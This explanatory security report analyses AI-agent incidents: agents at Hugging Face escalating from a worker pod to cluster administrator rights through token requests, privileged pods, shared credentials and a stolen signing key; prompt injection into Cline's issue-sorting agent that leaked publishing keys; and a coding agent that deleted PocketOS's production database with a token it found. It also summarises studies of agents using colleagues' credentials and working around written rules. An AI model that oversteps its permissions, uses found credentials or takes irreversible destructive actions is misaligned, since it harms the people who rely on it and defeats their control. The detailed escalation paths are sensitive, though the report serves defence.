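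Other agents got much further from the same starting point, because a machine can also request new tokens for service accounts. They requested tokens for the storage driver, a program that connects pods to their disks, and the control server issued tokens that were each valid for 24 hours. As trackr.live points out, the agents got these tokens through the documented procedure, not by stealing them.

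The storage driver's account had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster. The agents used it to start a privileged pod with access to the host machine's entire disk, which let them take full control of the machine. No admission rule (a check on what a new pod may contain) blocked the pod. According to Intelliway, going from the first foothold to full control of a machine took 4 hours and 53 minutes. The agents then spread across eleven machines, using pods that restarted when deleted.

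The machine's effective authority explains why some requests were refused and others succeeded. Its direct permissions, P, did not include reading secrets. But S, which covers what services will do on request, included issuing tokens for the storage driver, and the next round of the calculation added everything the driver could do. An administrator who tested the machine's identity by requesting a secret would have seen a correct refusal and could easily have concluded that the workers were safely confined.

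trackr.live considers the driver's overly broad role the most damaging authorisation mistake. Tighter rules on token requests might not have made up for it. Recent versions of Kubernetes restrict which services a machine can request tokens for, but not which accounts the tokens belong to, so trackr.live thinks this restriction would very likely have allowed the request.

Misuse is also difficult to detect, because every machine in a cluster normally requests such tokens all day. trackr.live suggests an alert that triggers when a machine requests a token for an account that has no pod on that machine. A storage driver commonly has a pod on every machine, so this request might not have triggered that alert.

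### One secret with 136 keys

Kubernetes stores passwords and keys in objects called Secrets. The agents read several of them, including a production Secret that held 136 keys. Accounts differ slightly on which identity the agents used. According to trackr.live, they accessed the Secrets with tokens for other services, while OpenAI says that an agent read the most important credential with a compromised worker's service-account token.

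Kubernetes grants permission to read a Secret as a whole, so a program that needs one of the 136 keys also gets the other 135, as does anyone who takes over that program. Probably no single program used them all. Splitting the Secret would have meant maintaining many more permissions, which is probably why teams put keys together. Tailscale, which makes the private network software that Hugging Face used, writes that fixing such a store used to be "a to-do item somewhere in a security team's low-priority list". Splitting the Secret would have protected the keys only for a while, because an administrator can read every Secret in the cluster.

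The cloud provider encrypts stored Secrets by default, but this did not stop the agents from reading them. The encryption protects against someone who steals the disk. The agents requested the Secrets from the control server, which decrypts a Secret for any caller with permission to read it.

### The connector that several clusters trusted

The agents got an internal connector's credential from the stored secrets. OpenAI describes the connector as part of Hugging Face's tool for managing access to its clusters. Such a tool needs some access to each cluster it serves, but several clusters accepted the same credential, and the connector's account was in a built-in Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says a provisioning error put the account in that group. According to Hugging Face, as trackr.live reports, the agents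 had administrator rights on two clusters within one second.

The shared credential and the connector's group membership would each have done less harm without the other. If each cluster had required its own credential, the agents would have become administrators of one cluster and then needed to find a way into the next. If the connector had only had the permissions to do its job, the shared credential would have let the agents into many clusters but allowed them to do little in any of them. The group membership was apparently an unnoticed mistake. Sharing the credential looks more like a choice made for convenience, and it spread the effects of the mistake to every cluster that accepted the credential.

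The connector's credential gave administrator rights directly to anyone who held it. By contrast, OpenAI intended the shared credential in its test environment only for installing packages, and that credential became dangerous because agents found other uses for the registry.

### How many clusters the agents administered

The two companies' accounts differ slightly on how far this went. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page account with OpenAI's much shorter one. A proper comparison only became possible with OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The table's figures for Hugging Face come partly from analyses by trackr.live, noze and Intelliway.

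| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters with administrator rights | Two, within one second | One, with "administrator-equivalent" access |
| Other clusters | Movement into "several internal clusters" | A privileged pod in one connected cluster, a pod in "a second connected cluster", and about 54 destinations listed |
| Machines and workers | A fleet across eleven machines | Code run on 41 workers, full control of at least one machine |
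| When the connector credential came into use | 22:43 UTC on 11 July | Around midnight on 11 July |

The counts of 41 workers and eleven machines can both be correct, because workers are pods and one machine can run many pods. The times may differ because the companies are describing different uses of the credential.

OpenAI's and Hugging Face's counts of administered clusters are harder to reconcile. OpenAI describes the access gained with the connector as "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access". Administrators can also make changes, so this may mean that the agents had administrator rights but used them there only to list what the cluster contained. If so, the counts differ because Hugging Face's is based on the rights the agents held and OpenAI's on what it can confirm they did.

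The distinction matters less for the other clusters than OpenAI's wording suggests. A privileged pod with the host's disk attached gives its user control of the machine it runs on and access to the credentials of other pods there. Someone who can start such pods on any machine in a cluster has nearly the same power as an administrator, whatever their account is called. OpenAI's summary of those hours refers to "administrative and host-level access across multiple Hugging Face clusters", which is closer to Hugging Face's version.

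The rights the agents held are a better measure of the design than the rights they used, because they could have used the rest at any time. The 54 clusters are destinations that the access tool advertised, and neither company reports administrator rights on all of them. The security newsletter tl;dr sec summarises the connector's effect as administrator access "everywhere in one second", but Hugging Face names only two clusters.

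### Why a stolen signing key defeats short-lived tokens

The agents also found the private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. Each token contains its holder's identity, the service it is for and its expiry time. The issuer signs the token with the private key, and each service checks the signature with the matching public key, usually without contacting the issuer. Companies give these tokens short lifetimes so that a stolen one soon becomes useless.

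Suppose that tokens last for a time L and that a thief steals a newly issued one at time t. The operator withdraws the public key at time R, and service i continues to trust its saved copy for a further time cᵢ. The stolen token then works at that service until

min(t + L, R + cᵢ)

A thief who steals the private key can sign a new token whenever the last one expires, so access continues until

R + cᵢ

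The expression no longer includes the lifetime L. As a hypothetical example, suppose that tokens last one hour, the operator withdraws the key two days after the theft, and a service refreshes its copy of the public keys every six hours. (Some services do refresh only every few hours, according to trackr.live.) A stolen token would work for at most an hour, but a stolen key could work for up to 54 hours. The operator may also take longer to notice that a key was stolen, because the issuer has no record of tokens it didn't issue.

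Making each token valid for only one service doesn't solve this either. It prevents a token stolen from one service from being used at another, but anyone who holds the signing key can create a new token naming any service. The trackr.live analysis first stated that this restriction would have limited the damage at Hugging Face, then corrected the claim.

A service can still refuse a correctly signed token if it separately checks whether the named user is allowed to perform the requested action. Hugging Face established that the forged tokens worked against the services the agents tried, but not that every service would have accepted them. OpenAI reports that on 12 July an agent used a forged token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account.

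The remedy is to keep the key in a hardware module or a cloud service that signs messages but never releases the key. An intruder then cannot take the key and use it a week later, as agents did with the registry's signing key at OpenAI. But an intruder who controls the issuer can still request signatures on any tokens they like for as long as they have access. trackr.live therefore recommends putting a small signing program in front of the key to check the user, service and lifetime in each request before having the token signed. The OpenSSH monitor works similarly. The drawback is that every new token requires a call to the signing service, so nobody can get one if the service is down.

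### Permissions that held and a private network that did not

The clearest failed attempts were the GPT-5.6 Sol agent's requests to the control server, which refused them. The refusals were easy to get around, since another agent could request the storage driver's token instead.

The agents obtained a token for a GitHub App, an identity that lets an automated program work on repositories. According to trackr.live, the token let them write code and open pull requests (proposals to merge a change) in a small subset of Hugging Face's internal repositories. OpenAI reports that agents downloaded four private repositories, modified one and opened a draft pull request. The change was not merged, released or deployed to production. Hugging Face checked its container images and published packages and found them clean.

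trackr.live credits a policy on what the build system may execute, which stopped malicious changes to the build scripts. This policy did not depend on who proposed a change, so a valid token wasn't enough to get past it. It did not stop everything, however. OpenAI says that the agents triggered the repository's automated build and got it to run code that sent a signal over the network. Even an unmerged proposal can therefore gain some authority if the build system runs it.

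It is also unclear how hard the agents tried to get their change released. noze describes the pull request as a way to probe the build system, and the agents may have learned what they wanted without a merge. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that "No unauthorized package shipped" doesn't mean that nobody had write access, which the agents did have in this case.

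The private network was less well protected. One of the 136 keys could enrol new devices in it, and the agents used it to enrol 181. According to Global Nerdy (2026), whose author works for a competitor of Tailscale, the key was reusable and never expired. Hugging Face used it to add automated test machines, so each new device received a test machine's access, which was more limited than an administrator's. Global Nerdy reports that the enrolled devices could see 22 others and reached internal networks used for building software. Being able to see a device doesn't necessarily mean being able to log in to it. OpenAI confirms, however, that the agents used the network credentials to bypass the protection on Hugging Face's code repositories and take data that it would otherwise have shielded.

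A test machine needs to join the network, often automatically and many times a day, but it doesn't need a permanent key that works from any computer. Tailscale argues that the key need not have existed, because a machine can prove its identity through its cloud provider each time it joins. This would limit enrolment to machines that Hugging Face runs. Agents controlling one of those machines could perhaps still have enrolled it, but they could not have used a copied key to add an outside computer. Tailscale sells some of the alternatives it recommends, though it also states that it should have been able to prevent the intrusion.

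SANS, a security training organisation, cites Hugging Face as saying that the agents took no user data. But trackr.live makes a narrower claim, that the only customer content they reached was five datasets whose names suggested cybersecurity tests. The narrower claim fits METR's findings about the agents' motives and OpenAI's account of the private file downloaded with a forged token. The agents could have reached much more, and the damage to customers seems to have stayed small mainly because the agents weren't looking for anything else.

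### What Hugging Face changed

Hugging Face listed its first measures on 16 July. It fixed the flaws in dataset processing, removed the agents' footholds and rebuilt the compromised machines. It revoked and replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the admission rules on its clusters. According to SANS, the company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure.

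The stricter admission rules may be the most valuable of these for the future. If another program turns out to have an unnecessary right to create pods, a rule that rejects privileged pods would stop it from using that right to take over a machine. Closing the dataset flaws was necessary, but by itself it would leave the same path from a worker to the clusters open to the next intruder. Replacing credentials locks out anyone who still has copies of the old ones, provided that every service has also stopped trusting the old signing key. But a new credential with the same permissions as the old one is just as dangerous if someone steals it.

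The 16 July list predates the full timeline and omits the storage driver's role, the connector's rights and the grouping of 136 keys in one Secret. Those three factors did more than the dataset flaws to turn control of one worker into administrator access.

Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had moved through the clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's detection software connected their actions while the intrusion was under way, but did not rate them as critical or page the on-call team.

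## How Cline's issue-sorting agent came to reach its publishing keys

Cline makes an open-source coding agent. In December 2025, the company set up a second AI agent to sort the bug reports and requests that people file about its software. Like the dataset workers at Hugging Face, this agent handled whatever strangers sent in, but it had narrow permissions and no publishing key. Two months later, someone outside the company used a key from the release side of the pipeline to publish an unauthorised version of Cline.

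Two first-hand accounts, Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) and Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026), agree on how the permissions connected the agent to the key. Khan is the security researcher who found the flaw and reported it to Cline on 1 January.

### Three workflows and their permissions

Cline develops its software on GitHub and uses GitHub Actions, which runs automated workflows at set times or when something happens in a repository. On 21 December, Cline added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude read and responded to each new issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could start this workflow by opening an issue. The agent could run shell commands, so anyone who controlled it could run any program on the temporary machine that hosted the workflow.

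The workflow's GitHub token could only read the code, which was public, and write to issues. The only stored key the workflow could reach was the one for calling Claude. Other workflows held the credentials for publishing Cline's code editor extension to the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, and its command-line program to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

| | Issue sorting | Nightly test release | Production release |
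|---|---|---|---|
| What started it | Anyone opening an issue | A nightly schedule | A release that a maintainer approved |
| Read strangers' text | Yes | No | No |
| Held publishing credentials | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loaded files from the build cache | Not by design | Yes | No |

A reviewer of this list would probably worry about the shell access and then feel reassured by the third row. The production workflow looks especially careful because it requires human approval and uses no cache.

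### The build cache that joined them

GitHub keeps a cache of packages and other build files for each repository. Cline's nightly workflow loaded its packages from this cache and ran them on a machine where the publishing credentials were available.

Any workflow that runs on a repository's main branch can read and write the same cache, even if its script never mentions caching. This gave the issue-sorting workflow a permission that it didn't need and that appeared nowhere in its configuration, another case of ambient authority.

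A GitHub workflow cannot overwrite an existing cache entry, and the issue-sorting workflow lacked permission to delete one. But GitHub removes old entries when a repository exceeds its storage limit, so a workflow that can add entries has some control over which ones remain. Khan writes that GitHub used to do this clean-up once a day and began doing it immediately in November 2025, which made tampering much easier. The change reduced protection for teams that already had a similar setup.

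The effective-authority calculation takes two rounds for Cline. The agent's workflow starts with permission to read code, write to issues and write to the cache. The first round adds the ability to run code in the nightly workflow, because that workflow runs what it finds in the cache. The second round adds the three publishing credentials that such code can read. The same shortcut ran from the tester to the release stage in the four-stage example, but at Cline it started from the stage that read strangers' text.

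### Why a test credential could publish real releases

Khan points out that Cline may have stored separate credentials for publishing test versions and real ones, but separating them would have made no difference.

The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX issue tokens to a publisher, not for a particular extension. Cline published its nightly and production extensions under one publisher account, so a token for either could publish both. npm can limit a token to a single package, which is better, but Cline published nightly and production versions of its command-line program as the same package. (npm's older, less restricted tokens had already gone by then, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).)

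The maintainer approval and the absence of a cache protected the production workflow, but the stores checked only the token, not which workflow a request came from. Anyone with the nightly token could therefore publish a production release without using the production workflow. To work out what a credential can do, a team has to check what the receiving service will accept, rather than rely on the credential's name or the job that normally uses it.

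Khan recommended publishing nightly versions as a separate package, with a token limited to that package, and using a separate publisher account for them in the extension stores. Nightly users would have to install them under a new name, but a stolen nightly credential could then harm only those users.

### The release of 17 February

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, an unknown person used Cline's npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. According to OSV's security advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the only change was an added installation script. The script installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent that runs on the user's own machine. Version 2.3.0 was current for about eight hours, until Cline published a clean version at 11:23. Cline marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30. The editor extensions were not affected.

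The usual figure of about 4,000 installations comes from *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), and it counts downloads. The security company grith turned it into the headline *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, but automated builds also download packages, and one machine can do so repeatedly. The count is plausible, since *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to the incident, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

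Opinions on the incident's severity vary widely. The advisory rates it low, and Plate thinks the incident resembles a prank. Likhith warns that OpenClaw's background service could give an attacker lasting access, though Plate found that the rogue version did not install or start it. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, disagrees, calling the severity "as high as it gets".

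The low rating is fair for what the release did to users, but it understates what the key allowed, since its holder could have put any program in that package. The nightly workflow also held credentials for the extension stores. Cline reports more than five million installations of its extension, and many of them update automatically. Cline's audit found no unauthorised releases in either store.

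### Why revoking the keys fell short

Khan wrote to Cline three more times after the report of 1 January and got no substantive answer, so on 9 February he published his findings. Cline removed the issue-sorting workflow within 30 minutes, but someone had probably taken the keys already. Bargury traced the attack to an issue that an unknown account opened on 28 January. Khan had tested the flaw on a public copy of the repository, and Bargury thinks the attacker found the flaw there. Cline's nightly workflow failed suspiciously between 31 January and 3 February.

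Bargury could not recover the attacker's deleted scripts, so the link between that issue and the stolen token is an inference, though a strong one. It fits the dates better than the account in *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) by Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline. In that account, an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure, but by then the flawed workflow no longer existed and only the key still worked.

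Cline successfully replaced its tokens for the two extension stores, but the exposed npm token still worked because the company had deleted the wrong npm token. Staff then checked npm's token page for the whole organisation, which showed zero active tokens. According to Cline, that page did not list the exposed token.

Cline had another chance to catch the mistake on 10 February, when an anonymous person told Khan that they held working npm and OpenVSX credentials, and Khan passed this on. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything. It had also compared every release since 21 December with its source code and found nothing unauthorised. The comparison showed that nobody had yet published with a stolen token, but it could not show whether the token still worked.

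The most direct check would have been to try authenticating to npm with the old token and confirm that it was rejected. That requires keeping the token until the check is done, which people replacing keys in a hurry may not think to do. A list of active tokens is weaker evidence because the list may be incomplete.

### What the fixes separate

Cline removed the cache from every workflow that handles publishing credentials. Other workflows can still leave files in the cache, but no release job runs those files. Each release takes a few minutes longer because the job has to download its packages again. Cline also has to keep the cache out of any release workflow it adds later, since GitHub makes the cache available to all of them by default.

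The other main fix is what npm calls trusted publishing, which replaces stored publishing keys with the identity of a workflow. A package's owner tells npm which repository and workflow may publish it. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed token that identifies it, and npm accepts this token for a short time in place of a stored key. npm also attaches provenance, a signed record of the package's source code and the workflow that built it.

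grith claims that this change alone would have prevented the attack and that Cline wasn't using it at the time. Registry records that Plate published contradict both points. They include a nightly version that a GitHub workflow published under its own identity. The timestamp in its version number falls about 50 minutes after the rogue release and seven hours before the clean one. Cline had thus already set up trusted publishing, but npm continued to accept the stored token as well. Adding a safer way to publish does nothing to an attacker who holds a key for the old way.

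npm has a setting that closes the old way. It rejects every stored token for a package, while credentials issued to a workflow continue to work, as Optimism explains in its advice to maintainers. With this setting on, it would not have mattered which token Cline's staff deleted.

Trusted publishing also identifies only the workflow and doesn't check the code running inside it. If the nightly workflow had used trusted publishing but still loaded its packages from the shared cache, a tampered package could have published a release under the workflow's identity. However, the attacker would have had to publish while the job was running, and could not have stolen a key and used it nearly three weeks later. The workflow therefore needed both fixes, using trusted publishing and no longer loading packages from the shared cache.

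Later attacks on npm confirm this limit. Arrange Act Assert describes a worm that used projects' own release pipelines to publish hundreds of malicious versions, many with genuine provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September a compromised package in another campaign also had valid provenance. When the release workflow is weak, provenance "just faithfully records a compromised build", according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy*. The registry's check can also be faulty, and *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports one such flaw.

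Missing provenance is still a useful warning. StepSecurity, the company Likhith writes for, flagged the rogue Cline release 14 minutes after it appeared, partly because it came from a user account and had no provenance. npm could in principle refuse to install a version that lacks provenance if earlier versions had it. Plate asks package managers to support roughly this.

Khan proposed separating nightly and production releases, but grith's list of fixes from Cline's post-mortem doesn't include this. If both kinds of release still use one npm package, the nightly workflow's identity is probably enough to publish a version that ordinary users install.

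### Other agents in build and release workflows

Cline's arrangement was not unusual. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes ready-made components that projects use to run Claude, Codex and Gemini in GitHub workflows, where the agents sort issues, review code and help with releases. An agent may inherit the workflow's files, token permissions and external credentials. *GitInject* (2026) reports that some configurations also let the agent start other workflows, which gives it a way to reach permissions its own workflow lacks. Cline's documentation includes a sample workflow in which an agent responds to issue comments.

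The closest parallel is at OpenAI. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) describes a path from the agent labelling issues for OpenAI's Codex coding tool, through GitHub's cache, towards the Codex package on npm. OpenAI's agent ran in a sandbox, which the researchers first had to escape, whereas Cline's agent had an ordinary shell. The structure is otherwise very similar, and the Cline incident had made it public nine months earlier.

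This kind of attack doesn't require an AI agent. Bargury found that the account behind the Cline issue had targeted a test repository at the software company New Relic a day earlier. The workflow there was an ordinary script that inserted outsiders' text into a command. The same mistake is easier to make with an agent that has a shell, because the agent routinely reads outsiders' text and decides what to run.

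### An outside attacker and a compliant model

An outside attacker caused the Cline incident through prompt injection. Nothing suggests that Claude was seeking the publishing keys or had information that they were nearby. In Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, followed the injected instruction every time. It ran one command, and the attacker's software carried out the remaining steps. The incident therefore gives no evidence about how often a model would look for a way to get such keys on its own, or whether it could reach them.

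The Cline incident shows that an ordinary company's pipeline contained a path to its publishing keys, even though the agent's token had sensible limits. Anything in control of the agent's shell could have used that path, including a misbehaving model. The incident doesn't show whether a model would do this without an outsider's instructions, but OpenAI's agents, without instructions from any outsider, used a signing key that earlier agents had left in a shared cache.

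Cline could have let only trusted contributors start the agent, or kept issue titles out of its instructions. Either change would have made this attack harder, but neither would have restrained a misbehaving model. Khan also advised removing the agent's access to the shell and its ability to edit files, leaving it able to read files and make a few necessary calls to GitHub. That restriction, like keeping the cache out of release jobs, applies whether the commands come from an attacker or the model itself.

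Trusted publishing offers little protection if the misbehaving model runs inside the release workflow, because npm will accept whatever the model publishes under the workflow's identity. A project that uses an agent there needs an approval step that the agent cannot complete or alter, or it should let the agent draft the release notes and leave publishing to a separate job.

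## The token a coding agent found at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. No outsider was involved, unlike in the Cline case. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. While working on another task, it ran into an obstacle and used a token it found in a file.

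The next day, while the data was still missing, PocketOS founder Crane described the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. It needed a token for Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single request, which deleted the volume holding the production data in nine seconds.

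When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence of how it chose an action, but nothing suggests a hostile aim. The agent was wrong about what the volume contained. It still searched for a token and deleted the volume deliberately, and nobody at PocketOS had asked it to do either.

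### What the token was for and what it allowed

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains with Railway's command-line tool. It also allowed every other operation in Railway's programming interface (API), including deleting volumes. Crane says that Railway's token-creation process gave no warning of this, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known. The agent's effective authority started as the permissions its task gave it in staging, then grew to include the company's whole Railway account when it read one file.

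Crane writes that Railway had no narrower tokens and that every token was "effectively root". But in Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that customers could limit a project token to a single environment. PocketOS's token had account-wide access, the maximum. Abdelwahab concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

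Crane was therefore wrong about environments but seems to have been right about operations. The three kinds of token differ in where they work, and Abdelwahab mentions no way to restrict one to managing domains, though Railway does offer finer permissions for outside apps that act for a user. The domains probably belonged to the production service, in which case the correct project token might also have been able to delete the production volume. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, but the agent probably couldn't have used it to manage the domains.

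### What happened to the backups

Railway stored a volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, and warned in its documentation, which Crane quotes, that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The token therefore gave the agent authority over both the data and these backups. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

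Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters, whether or not a customer has set up backups. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, Tom's Hardware reported. Abdelwahab confirms that the customer has all of it back, and says the deletion had made the backups "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard. The statement doesn't specify which copy Railway used, but at least one survived the deletion.

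Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the dashboard, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups.

Other companies cannot count on such a recovery. In July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported that the newer Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

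### What an instruction could have prevented

Four separate failures contributed to the loss at PocketOS. An instruction to the agent could have helped with two of them.

| Failure | Could an instruction have prevented it? | What would have worked whatever the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| The token allowed more than its purpose required | No, only Railway could limit what a token allows | A token that can only manage domains |
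| An agent on an unrelated task could read the token | No, but "use only the credentials for this task" might have stopped its use | Running the agent where it cannot read that file |
| Railway deleted the volume without confirmation or delay | No, but "ask before deleting anything" might have stopped the request | A delay, or an approval that the agent cannot give |
| The backups were under the same authority as the data | No | A copy that the token cannot delete |

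PocketOS had rules for the agent, which the agent quoted afterwards. It was not to guess, and never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. The rule's author had a different accident in mind, since Git is a program for tracking versions of code and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. A person would see that the rule applied even more strongly to a production database, and the agent wrote as much after the data was gone. Crane concludes that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

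Confirmation can fail in a similar way. If Railway's API had only required the word DELETE, the agent could have supplied it. Crane therefore asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as one sent to a person by text message. A delay has the advantage of working even if nobody is paying attention at the time of the request, as long as someone notices within two days.

### How well written rules restrain agents

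Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, built a test that closely resembles PocketOS. The agent's own token has expired or belongs to the wrong environment, a much broader token is in a file the task doesn't need, and the documentation describes a destructive administrator command. Dhuri ran three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) on this test and three others designed to tempt them, with permission prompts turned off. Only some runs included a one-page file of rules. In three of the four tests, a simple filter in front of the service blocked and logged forbidden requests.

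In all five runs without the rules file, OpenCode used an access token it had found. In the five runs with the file, that token never reached the service, but in one of them OpenCode sent an administrator token from a backup file to the destructive command, and the filter blocked it. Across 90 runs behind the filter, agents attempted something forbidden in three of the 45 without rules and two of the 45 with them. All five attempts came from OpenCode, and none got through. These numbers are too small to tell whether the rules made attempts rarer. Because of a scripting error, Dhuri also never ran these two conditions without the filter.

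*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested similar behavior in 100 real coding sessions from public repositories. Lim and Neo cut each session partway through, and a second model then wrote the user's messages and the results of the agent's commands. In one scenario, the agent must submit code, the server rejects its credential, and a colleague's valid credential is in a nearby file. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra each used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek most often. These rates understate how often the agents use the credential once they find it, because in some sessions the agent never ran a command that would have revealed it.

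At a misuse rate of 1% per session, the chance of at least one misuse over 100 independent sessions of this kind is 63%. At a rate of 6%, it is 99.8%.

A second scenario tests whether agents follow a written rule. The agent has to edit a read-only file. Without a rule, the models tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, often by changing the file's permissions. Lim and Neo then repeated the sessions with a project rule that forbade editing such files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped trying to get around the protection, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 sessions. In one of them, it described the rule as "a hard constraint from the project" and then reasoned that it needed to work around it.

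These sessions used no real machine, and a DeepSeek model both ran the scenarios and judged the results. But a human checker could decide 18 cases from these two scenarios and agreed with the judge on all of them.

So rules are clearly worth writing. *Overeager Coding Agents*, a study from May that ran about 7,500 trials on 500 harmless tasks, found a similar result. Removing the sentence that stated what the agent was authorised to do raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). But a rule's effect depends on the model, and a team that switches models may not find out that the rule affects the new one differently until something goes wrong.

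A permission restrains an agent only if the agent lacks the authority to change it. Making a file read-only can therefore be as weak as an instruction, because a coding agent usually runs under the account that owns the files, and a file's owner can remove its read-only setting.

### Why coding agents inherit a developer's access

The agent at PocketOS could read the token because a coding agent normally runs as an ordinary program under its user's account. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* says the agent "runs as you". It can open any file the developer can, and it inherits the environment variables of the shell the developer launched it from. Tools for GitHub or a cloud provider often save a login on the machine, which gives the agent ambient authority that the developer may never have decided to grant.

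Developers keep this arrangement because it works immediately. To run a program and its tests, an agent often needs the same database password and service keys as the person who wrote them. To set up a separate account, someone would have to work out which credentials it needs and give it its own copies. Developers also add to the credentials an agent inherits. Radware's *The New .env* examined live keys in the instruction files that people write for their agents. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a key this way, the key appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation, which suggests that someone had pasted it in to get the agent working.

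GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting secrets, counted 33,185 of them on 6,943 machines infected in one attack on software packages, an average of almost five per machine. Most of these machines were build servers, not laptops. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that agents used outside programming, in customer databases and project trackers, also often run on an employee's credentials. The service then cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's, a failure that *Agent Authenticator* (2026) identifies in five incidents.

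The inherited access includes things no developer would think of as a tool. Casa, a bitcoin security company, describes an agent on an employee's computer that tried to take the saved logins from every browser on the machine so it could sign in as the employee. The employee noticed and stopped it before any data left the machine. The company's monitoring software also raised an alert, because on the machine itself this looks the same as theft by malware.

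### Secrets exposed by accident

An agent can also expose a credential without using it. When it reads a file or prints its environment variables, the contents enter the model's context. They usually go to the company that runs the model, and may be saved in a session log or copied into new code. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that existing secret scanners do not cover these routes, because they look for keys written in source code.

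In November 2026, *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that an assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables on the computer. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files and exposed live production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. The evidence appears to come from NordLayer, since TechRadar, which published the article, tagged it with the name of NordLayer's monitoring product, AI Scout. That product inspects what people and coding agents send to AI services (Foroudian, 2026, *AI Scout*), so NordLayer has a commercial interest in such cases. The report also relies partly on the assistant's own admission. The behaviour is still easy to believe, because reading a whole file is the quickest way to find one setting in it.

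Dhuri's experiment produced a small, unplanned example of exposed credentials, because the test software had left API keys for four AI companies in every agent's environment. In one of several hundred runs, an agent listed its environment and printed all four keys. No agent used another company's key.

Sometimes the tool itself exposes credentials. Claude Code's approval prompt, which is meant to protect the user, lets them approve a command and choose not to be asked again. Claude Code then saves the command in a settings file, along with any password it contains, and some developers publish this file with their code. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026)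 gives a somewhat lower total, with 1,122 secrets in the settings file for a single machine and 1,160 in shared settings, older versions and saved chats. A security specialist writing for ironPeak had described making the same mistake in February.

Counts like Apiiro's don't measure how often an agent exposes a secret, because nobody knows how many repositories had none. GitGuardian provides one of the few available rates. According to Endor Labs, it found a secret in 3.2% of code changes made with Claude Code, compared with a baseline of 1.5%. The agent may not cause the whole difference, since people who use it may also work faster or have less experience. *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt* (Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman, 2025), a controlled study at Microsoft, analysed over 12,000 actions by five models on 93 software setup tasks and found insecure actions in 21% of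 the runs. However, this figure includes insecure actions of every kind, and the models are now old. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that no benchmark yet measures leaks under realistic working conditions.

### Whether narrower access makes agents less useful

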